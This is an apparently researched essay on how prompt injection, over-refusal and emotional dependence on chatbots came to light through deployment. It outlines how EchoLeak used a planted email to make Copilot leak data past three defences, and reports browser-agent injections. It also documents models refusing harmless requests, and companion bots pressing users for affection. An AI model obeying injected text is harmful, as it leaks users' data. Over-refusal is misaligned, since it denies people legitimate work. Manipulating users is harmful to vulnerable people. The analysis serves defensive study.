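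*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how the attack worked. The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like ordinary business correspondence. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with the company's own documents. Instructions in the email make Copilot put confidential details into a link to outside content. The employee's software loads that content automatically, which sends the details to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. Aim's researchers got past three Microsoft defenses: a filter to catch injected instructions, another to remove outside links from answers, and a list of approved addresses from which the software could load content.

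Microsoft fixed the flaw in May, before Aim published its findings on 11 June, and there was no evidence that anyone but researchers had used it. Reddy and Gujral therefore go too far when they call it the first known case in which someone "weaponized" a prompt injection to steal data from a production system. In February 2024, researchers had already reported another flaw in the same product that attackers could exploit starting with a phishing email. EchoLeak's main contribution was to show that a prompt injection could defeat several defences in succession, in a product that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted by mid-2024.

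Browser agents made injection more dangerous because they can click and type on websites where the user has logged in. OpenAI launched one, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that within days, users had posted successful injections, including one that used buttons on a web page to change the contents of the clipboard. OpenAI had anticipated some of these attacks and offered a mode in which the agent worked without the user's account credentials, and another that kept users alert when the agent was on a sensitive site.

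In December, OpenAI updated Atlas to deal with a new class of injections. Although Atlas was already public, the company had found the class through its own automated red teaming, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that this testing uses reinforcement learning to discover attacks before criminals do.

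### What people have put on real websites

More than three years after the first demonstrations, Google published the results of a search for injected instructions on the public web. Its researchers scanned Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages each, for phrases typical of such instructions. They then used Google's Gemini model to classify the intent of each suspicious passage and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection.

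Many of the real cases were pranks. Other website owners wanted AI assistants to recommend their business, add context to a summary or stay away from the site. One tried to lure AI readers to a page that never finished loading. A few injections were meant to steal data or delete the user's files, but they were crude, and Google thought most came from individuals who were experimenting. It found few signs that attackers were using the advanced methods researchers had published.

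Malicious cases rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google counted attempts whether or not they succeeded, and it gave no total, so the increase could involve a few pages or thousands. Common Crawl leaves out most social media, and a search for familiar phrases will miss attackers who avoid them, as Aim's researchers did with EchoLeak.

Even so, no laboratory could have produced this evidence, because website owners had little reason to write instructions for AI systems until those systems were visiting their sites. Greshake and colleagues had foreseen hidden advertising and biased search results, but had paid less attention to people who just wanted AI agents to leave them alone. As with the medical spam that OpenAI found among GPT-3's customers, researchers got a better idea from real use of who would exploit a known weakness and why.

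### How often attacks succeed

Developers now measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts or test scenarios in which an attacker makes the model do what they want. Anthropic has published especially detailed figures, which vary greatly with the task. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat reported in February 2026, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface and reasoned at length, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, at least one had succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases without additional safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

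Repeated attempts had also worked on the earlier Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed more than 99 percent of the time. The lower figure suggests that some test cases were much harder to attack than others, and a real attacker may be able to look for the easy ones.

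Safeguards around the model, such as filters, don't always help much. In browser tests of Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. The attacker succeeded in 8.0 percent of attempts against the model alone, 7.6 percent with older safeguards, and 1.4 percent with improved safeguards.

The figures for newer models are better. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in 7.03 percent of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09 percent with safeguards. VentureBeat reported a rate of about 31 percent in browser tests before safeguards. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that Opus 4.8's successor, Opus 5, had improved most in resistance to prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers failed in all 129 browser test scenarios. In Gray Swan's more general test, the success rate after 15 attempts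 fell from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent for Opus 5.

In 2023, Greshake and colleagues expected models to become easier to hijack as they got better at following instructions. For Anthropic's models, training and safeguards seem to have outweighed that effect, at least in these tests. But the tests covered only 129 scenarios. By the rule of three, zero successful attacks in that many scenarios is compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3 percent in similar ones.

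A company can use these prompt injection rates as a release criterion, but only if it decides in advance what rate would stop a launch.

### Can developers solve the problem?

In March 2023, OpenAI published ChatML, a text format that labels which words come from the developer, the user and the model. In a passage that Vice quoted, the company wrote that this offered a chance to "mitigate and eventually solve injections". By December 2025, OpenAI was comparing prompt injection to online scams and calling it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported, although the company was still optimistic about reducing the risk.

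The NCSC also became more pessimistic. It had once suggested that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). David C now thinks it could be worse. Developers can label data, train models to prioritise genuine instructions and try to detect attacks, but he argues that all of these impose a distinction between data and instructions that the model itself lacks. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

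David C recommends limiting what the system can do after an attack succeeds, using ordinary software that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. One rule, which came from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model's permissions should drop to the level of the person whose text it is processing. An assistant could then summarise an email from a stranger, but it couldn't open confidential files while doing so. If the remaining risk is too high, David C says, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

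These limits make assistants less useful. People want Copilot to combine outside email with internal documents, and Reddy and Gujral acknowledge that separating the two could make it ignore relevant information. In 2023, Greshake told Vice that he expected Microsoft to restrict Bing Chat until researchers could offer stronger guarantees.

The results for Opus 5 are compatible with the NCSC's position, since David C accepts that developers can make attacks less likely. Whether prompt injection has been "solved" depends largely on what the word means. A parameterised query stops SQL injection whatever the attacker types, whereas a low success rate shows only that a particular set of attacks usually failed. An occasional successful attack may be tolerable for an assistant that summarises news articles, but probably not for one that can transfer money.

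### Could a design review have found it before launch?

Microsoft could probably have found indirect prompt injection before it released Bing Chat. Security reviewers would normally ask who can write each piece of text that a system reads, and what the system can do after reading it. Anyone can publish a web page, and Bing Chat read web pages while talking to people who might trust it with personal information. It had been public knowledge since September 2022 that GPT-3 could obey instructions in the text it was supposed to process. OpenAI, which supplied Bing Chat's model, had known since May 2022. Greshake and colleagues reasoned from much the same facts and tested their idea on a mock-up, and the attack turned out to work on Bing Chat too.

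The step to indirect injection may look easier in hindsight than it was. Selvi's definition of injection was broad enough to include web pages, since it covered attackers who control any of the data a model receives, but in all his examples the attacker is the person who submits the text. The WebGPT researchers considered the risks of the browsing model they had built, but missed this one. A reviewer who relied too heavily on the comparison with SQL injection might also have recommended a filter and assumed that would solve the problem.

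A design review could have identified the underlying danger, which was that Copilot handled strangers' emails and confidential files together. It could not have shown how often attacks would succeed, because that depends on the model and requires testing, and it might not have revealed the exact route that EchoLeak took through Microsoft's defences. Replaying ordinary conversations would have helped little, because they would not contain attacks that nobody had yet written. Somebody had to attack the finished product to find the route, as Aim's researchers did. Microsoft could have hired people to do that before any customer used Copilot.

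## Did it take users to show that models refuse too much?

Training a model to refuse requests more readily can make it harder to misuse, but it also turns away more people who mean no harm. In 2023, someone complained on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, that Anthropic's Claude 2.1 had refused to "kill" a Python process, which only means stopping a running program. Such complaints brought over-refusal to public attention. But Anthropic's researchers had described the problem in April 2022, nearly a year before the company released its first chatbot.

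### How training produces false refusals

Safety training rewards a model for refusing harmful requests and penalises it for answering them. If the word "kill" appears in the training examples mostly in dangerous requests, the model can earn a high reward by reacting to the word, without learning the difference between killing a process and killing a person. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) call this lexical overfitting and think it probably causes most false refusals. They couldn't confirm this for the models they tested because the developers hadn't published their training data. But the mechanism was already familiar, and they cite research from as early as 2018 on the same kind of error in other text classifiers.

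Some false refusals would remain even if models understood words better, because some requests are ambiguous. A shopkeeper may ask which shoplifting methods to look out for, and a thief could send the same message. The developer has to decide how much suspicion justifies a refusal.

Suppose a filter gives each request a danger score from 0 to 1, and 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful. With invented error rates, two possible thresholds compare as follows:

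| | Refuse above 0.8 | Refuse above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered (of 100) | 30 | 5 |
| Harmless requests refused (of 9,900) | 99 | 990 |

Lowering the threshold prevents 25 harmful answers and adds 891 false refusals, or about 36 for each harmful answer prevented. The stricter setting is worthwhile only if a harmful answer is at least 36 times as bad as a false refusal. If 10 requests in 10,000 were harmful and the filter's error rates stayed the same, the ratio would be about 360. To choose well, a developer needs to know how common harmful requests are among its users and how bad each kind of error is, and a set of test prompts can't supply either.

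### What Anthropic found before it had a chatbot to sell

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues had paid workers talk to Anthropic's experimental models. In some tasks, the workers asked for help and chose the more helpful of two replies. In others, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply, which showed what it should avoid. Many of the early models trained on these choices gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure.

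Bai and colleagues thought they had trained too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness. A reply like "I can't answer that" probably earns a good harmlessness score, and learning when to use it is easier than learning to be helpful. The data made the problem worse because the workers had picked the more harmful reply, so the examples taught the models what not to do but gave little idea of a good response to a harmful request. The researchers wanted the models to act more like a "hostage negotiator", explaining the objection and trying to change the person's mind. They partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help.

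In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues aimed, among other things, to eliminate evasive answers. They wrote that their earlier assistant had often refused controversial questions, and that after one objectionable message it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. They traced this to the workers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful messages. In the new method, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers using a short list of written principles. A model also replaced people in judging which answers were less harmful. The resulting assistants were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness, and they explained their objections.

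Evasiveness is slightly different from over-refusal, though. *Constitutional AI* mostly changed how a model turns down a harmful request, and a model that explains its objections politely can still refuse a harmless one, such as a question about how to stop a Python process. The 2022 work gave Anthropic a correct account of the cause, but Claude 2.1 still made this mistake.

Later research supports the account. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models, which score another model's answers during its training. Those trained only on harmlessness data did well on harmlessness tests, except when answering appropriately was better than refusing.

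### Llama 2, Claude 2.1 and the first benchmarks

Meta released Llama 2, a family of downloadable models, in July 2023. People soon shared anecdotes about its chat version refusing plainly safe questions, and XSTest appeared the following month as a way to check those anecdotes. Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe questions, 25 for each of ten types, including double meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), figures of speech and historical events. They added 200 unsafe counterparts because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the safe questions alone.

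With Meta's original system prompt, the largest Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38 percent of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6 percent, for instance by objecting to a question before answering it. It refused most often when violent words appeared in a harmless setting such as a video game, fully refusing 24 of 25 such questions. GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4 percent of the safe questions, mostly those about the private details of fictional characters. A small model from Mistral refused almost none of the safe questions but also answered most of the unsafe ones.

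Without the system prompt, Llama 2's full refusals of safe questions fell to 14 percent, and it still fully answered none of the unsafe ones. On this test, at least, much of the extra caution had not made the model safer. Meta removed the prompt after an early version of the paper and other criticism, so users and researchers both contributed to the fix.

User complaints inspired XSTest, but the researchers wrote its questions themselves, with help from dictionaries and GPT-4. They acknowledged that real users were unlikely to ask some of these questions, such as the one about James Bond's social security number. The 38 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often Llama 2 refused ordinary people.

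*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) cites the Hacker News complaint about Claude 2.1, but language models wrote almost all of its prompts. One model invented harmful requests and rewrote each as five harmless ones that might still provoke a refusal, and three other models voted on which rewrites were actually safe. Claude 2.1 refused 73 percent of the resulting 80,000 prompts, and an early version of GPT-3.5 refused 49 percent. Claude 2.1 also refused 99.8 percent of a harder set of about 1,000 prompts, but that figure is inflated because the researchers included only prompts that at least three leading models had already refused.

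They generated prompts because random samples of natural ones had yielded very few refusals. This suggests that most requests are far from the borderline, so the problem may have been uncommon.

The 32 models in the study differed mainly in how cautious they were. Those that refused more harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings. Over three versions of GPT-3.5, refusals on the hard set fell from 57.4 to 12.7 percent, but the last version refused only 62 percent of toxic prompts. OpenAI seems to have fixed much of the over-refusal in that model by making it less cautious overall.

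According to Cui and colleagues, Anthropic said in its Claude 3 report that it had reduced over-refusal, but they still found a higher rate than in other companies' models. Claude 3 Opus, the most capable version, refused 91.0 percent of the hard prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved much more, refusing 43.8 percent.

### How often ordinary and specialist requests fail

Recent refusal rates vary widely by subject. *HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models on open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o explicitly refused 0.44 percent of them, and none of the other three refused more than 0.06 percent. No model refused any of the 400 questions in English, but GPT-4o refused 2 percent in Zulu, so a developer testing only in English would have missed these refusals.

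Models refuse people who defend computer networks much more often. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, examined 2,390 real requests from a competition in which students protect live systems against professional attackers. Models refused 12.2 percent of requests overall, 43.8 percent of those for system hardening (closing weaknesses before an attacker finds them), and none of those for analysing logs. Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused, even when the students made clear that they were defending.

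This is what we would expect from lexical overfitting. The words may not be the whole cause, because someone who analyses malware uses more of them than someone reading logs and also asks for riskier things. Still, Campbell gives a refusal rate for a real group of users doing legitimate work, which XSTest and OR-Bench could not provide.

A single refusal rate can also obscure which part of the system refused. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three layers: a classifier, which is a separate, smaller AI system that blocks requests it identifies as dangerous; the model's own written refusal; and a filter on the finished answer. On OR-Bench's hard prompts, the classifier blocked 17.4 percent of requests to Claude Opus 5 and the model itself refused another 6.2 percent, so retraining the model would leave most of those refusals in place.

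Even counting refusals is difficult. On a broader set of prompts, a program that searched for phrases that typically open a refusal put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8 percent, while a judge that assessed the responses put it at 20.9 percent. The model often began with a refusal and then answered.

### A launch with known false refusals

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it chose to over-refuse. It feared that the model could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, so it added classifiers that passed suspicious requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that these safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. That figure comes from real traffic, but it includes correct decisions as well as false alarms, and the rate varied widely between users. Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries,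 knowing that this would frustrate legitimate researchers.

Users complained at once. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, an article in The Register, quotes a bug report about a session in which the user had typed only "hello!". Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, reported that Fable 5 treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Silicon Canals noted that the model passed the question of what a prion is to its weaker substitute. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

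Anthropic learned little from most of this about whether the biology filter over-refused, because it had designed the filter to do so. The blocked "hello!" is better evidence that developers learn from deployment, since no sensible policy would call for blocking it. Users had also reported more than 30 false alarms from Claude Opus 4.7 in April, according to SC Media, including some involving structural biology and material for teaching security. Reports like these help a developer find particular mistakes, but they don't show how often such mistakes happen.

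Outsiders could also measure part of the problem without waiting for users to complain. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9 percent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a standard test of difficult academic knowledge. Anthropic could have run the same test before launch.

The company's later changes show how hard it is to improve both sides of the trade-off. At the end of June, Anthropic introduced a classifier that flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported 60 percent fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Part of that reduction came from a policy change that let people use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. Because requests to find vulnerabilities no longer counted as dangerous, the number of false positives could fall without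 the classifier becoming much more accurate.

Developers can reduce the trade-off by offering something between a full answer and a refusal, as Anthropic did with its weaker substitute model. Researchers are also trying to reduce false refusals by rewriting the refusals that models learn from. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes training some models only on the reasons for refusing, without the refusal itself. Such changes had a negligible effect on the models' general abilities.

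### What users revealed about the cost

Anthropic's experiments had established that over-refusal exists, and benchmarks could show which models were most prone to it. Its effects on people were much harder to learn without users. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) estimated one effect from existing records of real conversations, by comparing what users did after a model refused a request with what they did after the same model answered a nearly identical one. For about half of the models that could be measured precisely, a refusal lowered the rate at which users re-engaged by 3 to 17 percentage points. The others showed no clear effect.

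For one model, refusals even appeared to increase engagement, because persistent users kept retrying the request. Someone who rephrases a question five times may be worse off than someone who gives up and looks elsewhere, so engagement is a poor measure of how much refusals hurt users. It was also a poor measure of quality in OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o.

Users also can't report refusals they don't notice. Fable 5 originally had hidden limits on helping people develop advanced AI models. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make these limits visible.

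Röttger and colleagues argued in 2023 that false refusals make a model less useful but do not obviously cause harm, so developers could reasonably tolerate some of them. That was easier to accept when the typical refused question was about a video game. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), an article on refusals in cybersecurity, describes researchers who have passed Anthropic's or OpenAI's identity checks and still get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. In the article, Chris Anley of NCC Group says it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. Some teams have switched to open models on their own computers, where the original developer cannot help them or watch for misuse.

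The stakes may be even higher in biology. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers' work at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. OpenAI's executives were reportedly reluctant to refuse large numbers of biology questions because they feared obstructing this kind of work. A developer can estimate how often an unreleased model will refuse by replaying old conversations through it, but it would have to ask the outbreak investigators how the refusals had affected their work.

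## Was emotional dependence on chatbots foreseen?

People had noticed the beginnings of emotional attachment to chatbots more than fifty years before ChatGPT. By early 2023, companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, had shown how strong that attachment could become. It was much less clear how common dependence would be among users of general assistants like ChatGPT.

### ELIZA and later warnings

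In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in what a person typed and used fixed rules to turn the sentence into a reply. If someone typed "I am unhappy", for example, it could ask how long they had been unhappy. Although the program understood nothing, Weizenbaum found that it was very hard to convince some people that ELIZA wasn't human. He warned that it was dangerously easy to create an illusion of understanding.

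Joseph Weizenbaum's 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, describes how his secretary, who had watched him work on the chatbot ELIZA for months, asked him to leave the room after exchanging a few messages with it. He wrote that he had not realised that brief contact with such a simple program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

Weizenbaum had identified part of the mechanism. People readily attribute understanding to a program that seems to listen, even when they know how it works. But his evidence was anecdotes about short conversations, and he didn't follow anyone over time. His book mainly argues against giving computers tasks that call for human judgement, such as therapy. It doesn't predict that users will see less of their friends or find it hard to stop using the program.

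In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind expected people to place too much trust in chatbots that seemed human and to reveal private information that others could exploit. They were mostly worried about misplaced trust, which is related to emotional dependence but can occur without attachment.

Iason Gabriel and colleagues at Google DeepMind were much more specific in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (April 2024). They discussed emotional dependence as a harm in its own right and considered how developers might exploit it. They also warned that people who depend on an assistant may suffer if the company stops supporting it, which is close to what happened with GPT-4o sixteen months later. This was a good prediction about general assistants, but the same thing had already happened with a companion app.

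### What companion apps showed

Replika, released in 2017, gave researchers an early chance to study a large group of users who were attached to a chatbot. Linnea Laestadius and colleagues analysed Reddit posts from 2017 to 2021 in which Replika users described emotional dependence and its effects on their mental health. According to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), their main finding was that users felt Replika had its own needs and emotions that they had to look after.

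On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company strengthened its age checks and also removed erotic role-play, a subscription feature, for users everywhere. About half of Replika's users had designated their chatbot as a romantic partner. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) treats the removal as a natural experiment. Because the company changed the app suddenly and in response to a regulator, a sharp change in users' mood right afterwards probably resulted from the update.

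According to *Alignment Is Not Enough*, posts about mental health rose from 0.13 to 0.65 percent of all posts in Replika's Reddit forum after the company updated the app. Users' grief shows that some were strongly attached, and that a company could cause real distress by updating an app. It doesn't show that the relationship had been bad for them, since people grieve for good things too. The forum's members were also not typical users, and upset people have more reason to post.

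Some companion apps seem to encourage the attachment. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described chatbots that said they needed their users and kept pushing for more engagement. One constantly asked a woman to reassure it that she loved it. Another told a user whose parents didn't support her going to a concert that they might not understand how precious the experience was to her. These accounts resemble what Laestadius had found in the Reddit posts, although interviews can't show how common such experiences are.

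*Living with AI Companions* (2026) also surveyed a group of Character.AI users twice. On Character.AI, people talk to fictional characters and other personas. The study found that sustained companionship with these chatbots predicted lower well-being, and that less human contact likely linked the two. Users were not randomly assigned, so something else in their lives may have caused both the companionship and the lower well-being.

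Character.AI was also the subject of the best-known early lawsuits. In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued the company after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that he had become dependent on one of its chatbots and that the product's design was to blame. Other families later made similar claims. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the Florida case proceed, without ruling on whether the allegations were true. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026, the company and Google, which the families had also sued, agreed to settle several of the cases, including the one in Florida, so the court never decided whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death.

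### OpenAI's warning about GPT-4o

OpenAI saw a risk of emotional dependence when it gave GPT-4o a realistic voice, even though it didn't market ChatGPT as a companion. The *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) says, in a section on emotional reliance, that some people in early testing talked to the model as if they had a bond with it, for example by saying "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these cases looked harmless but wanted to study the effects over a longer period. It suggested that users might come to need less human contact, which could help lonely people but might also damage healthy relationships.

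The public had been able to use GPT-4o by text since May, but most users did not yet have the new voice, so OpenAI had identified the problem before it released the feature it considered most risky. Its theory about the voice was only partly right. In a preliminary analysis of 398,707 conversations, OpenAI found that most signs of emotional use were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text, but people had chosen whether to talk or type. When researchers later assigned people to voice or text at random, the model produced more emotional language in text.

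### What OpenAI and MIT measured

OpenAI studied the problem with MIT's Media Lab and published two papers in March 2025. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 3 million real conversations. To protect users' privacy, they had a language model read the conversations instead of people. The model checked each one for five broad themes, such as loneliness and possible dependence. If it found one, it looked for more specific signs, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT calling someone by a pet name.

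The researchers compared a random sample of people who used the new voice mode with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. The power users showed every sign more often. But even among about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, most people almost never showed most of the signs. Emotional conversations were concentrated among the top tenth of users, and a few people showed some signs in more than half of their conversations. Most power users changed little over time or became less emotional, while a small group became more emotional.

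The researchers also surveyed users and received 4,076 responses. Only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend, but those who did showed more signs of emotional use in their conversations, which suggests that the automatic analysis did detect emotional use. The researchers couldn't tell from the records whether ChatGPT had made anyone more emotional, because OpenAI didn't know what else was happening in users' lives.

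*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the second study, a randomised trial. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, gave them special ChatGPT accounts and asked them to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They paid $100 to each of the 981 people who completed the study. They randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. They also gave a third of the participants personal topics to discuss and another third non-personal topics, and let the rest talk about whatever they liked. This produced nine groups of about 109 people each.

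Questionnaires measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, contact with other people from 0 to 5, and both emotional dependence and problematic use from 1 to 5. Problematic use means use that is compulsive or otherwise unhealthy. The researchers did not record starting values for dependence and problematic use until the end of the first week, so the results leave out any earlier change.

On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the month but socialised less. Those who used ChatGPT most had significantly less social contact than before, and their dependence and problematic use had increased. The first version of the paper also reported several differences between the groups. For example, people who used voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text for the same length of time. But participants chose how long to use ChatGPT, so comparing those with equal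 usage partly undoes the random assignment.

The abstract of the revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects from the type of voice or conversation. The main remaining result is that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already becoming lonely may have used it more.

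Every participant in the trial used ChatGPT, so nobody knows whether loneliness would have fallen without it. About 61 percent of the people recruited are missing from the results, some because they used the chatbot too little. Most of those who stayed used it for little more than the required five minutes a day, so the trial included few of the heavy users who seemed most at risk.

A later analysis of the same trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), found that the topic of conversation did have an effect. Over the month, the share of participants who wanted to talk to AI about personal issues rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent, and the share who wanted to talk to a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent. Participants could choose both.

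The changes were largest among people with personal topics. The share of them choosing AI rose from 31.6 to 43.2 percent, while the share barely changed among people with non-personal topics. The groups started at different levels, but the researchers adjusted for this. People's stated preferences may differ from whom they turn to when they are upset. Even so, this is the trial's best evidence that personal conversations with a chatbot can change what people want from others.

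### When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

When OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested much as Replika's users had. Some wrote about the model as though they had lost a friend or partner. Users protested again when OpenAI prepared to retire the model in February 2026. OpenAI reported that by then only 0.1 percent of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, so a company looking only at total usage could easily have overlooked how much the model mattered to those who still used it.

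OpenAI had reason to expect that changing its models would upset some users. In its November 2024 survey, both the power users and the random sample seemed sensitive to changes in the model's voice or personality, and the power users reported slightly more distress about them. Replika users had already been upset when the company changed its chatbot without warning. Still, OpenAI gave users no transition period when it launched GPT-5.

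### How many people show signs of dependence?

OpenAI published its first estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* in October 2025. In a given week, about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. That would be about 1.2 million people, based on the 800 million weekly users OpenAI had recently reported. About 0.07 percent, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two groups may overlap.

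Such estimates are sensitive to small classification errors. Suppose that 1,500 of every million users are attached, and that a classifier detects 90 percent of them but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. It would flag 1,350 attached users and about 1,000 who are not. The estimate would be 0.235 percent instead of the true 0.15 percent, and more than 40 percent of the flagged users would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledged this problem and warned that its figures might change a great deal as its methods improved.

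The estimates also cover only what people reveal to ChatGPT. A user may never mention having stopped seeing friends, and someone who writes affectionately to a chatbot may still have a full social life.

OpenAI used the same definitions to improve its model. It estimated that an update had reduced unsuitable responses to emotionally reliant users by about 80 percent. On a difficult test of more than 1,000 conversations, the share of responses that met its standard rose from 50 to 97 percent. Clinicians who rated a smaller set of difficult conversations judged that the new model gave 42 percent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. Across all the mental health topics, however, clinicians agreed with one another about the right response only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

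OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models, fourteen months after the GPT-4o System Card and seven months after its studies with MIT. After the sycophancy episode, it had admitted that its research on the subject was not part of the launch review in April 2025. OpenAI did not say what score on the new tests would stop a launch.

### Delusions and lawsuits over ChatGPT

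Some people appeared to lose touch with reality during long conversations with ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had suffered mental health crises while talking to it. Nine went to hospital, and three died. Such cases gave OpenAI an urgent reason to investigate, but they don't show how often ChatGPT causes a crisis. Becoming ill may lead someone to talk to a chatbot more, and the chatbot may then make the illness worse by agreeing with them.

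In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. OpenAI denied responsibility. Lawyers filed seven more cases in November, some of which alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced users' delusions. OpenAI later reported that a court had coordinated several mental health cases into a single proceeding in California, which doesn't settle whether any of the allegations are true.

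### Do chatbots relieve loneliness or make it worse?

Much of the evidence that chatbots help comes from short studies. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) had people talk to chatbots given different instructions. Knowledge at Wharton reports that 15 minutes with a friendly, empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. A merely helpful chatbot had a smaller effect, and a useless one had none. People also felt less lonely when they talked to the friendly chatbot every day for a week.

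Studies that lasted longer, or that compared the chatbot with an ordinary activity, have been less encouraging. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for three weeks. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health, but the chatbot group reported a stronger desire for social contact after one and two weeks.

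UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week experiment with 296 first-semester university students. Each day, one group texted another student, a second chatted with a supportive AI "friend" and a third wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and the chatbot was no more effective than the journal.

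A much larger French experiment found that talking to chatbots made people lonelier. Fréget, Reshef and Senik, in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked some participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the 12,365 participants were divided equally between the two groups. By the end, people in the AI group were also less satisfied with life and more depressed than the others. They ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family, even though they had enjoyed the conversations.

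The French study is stronger than the OpenAI and MIT trial on this question because it had a control group that wasn't asked to talk to AI. But it measured the effect of asking people to confide in a chatbot, and people who seek one out may benefit more. Shi and colleagues found signs of this in two experiments with 944 people who described an emotional experience to either an AI or a stranger. AI support got better ratings than human support only from people who had wanted to talk to an AI.

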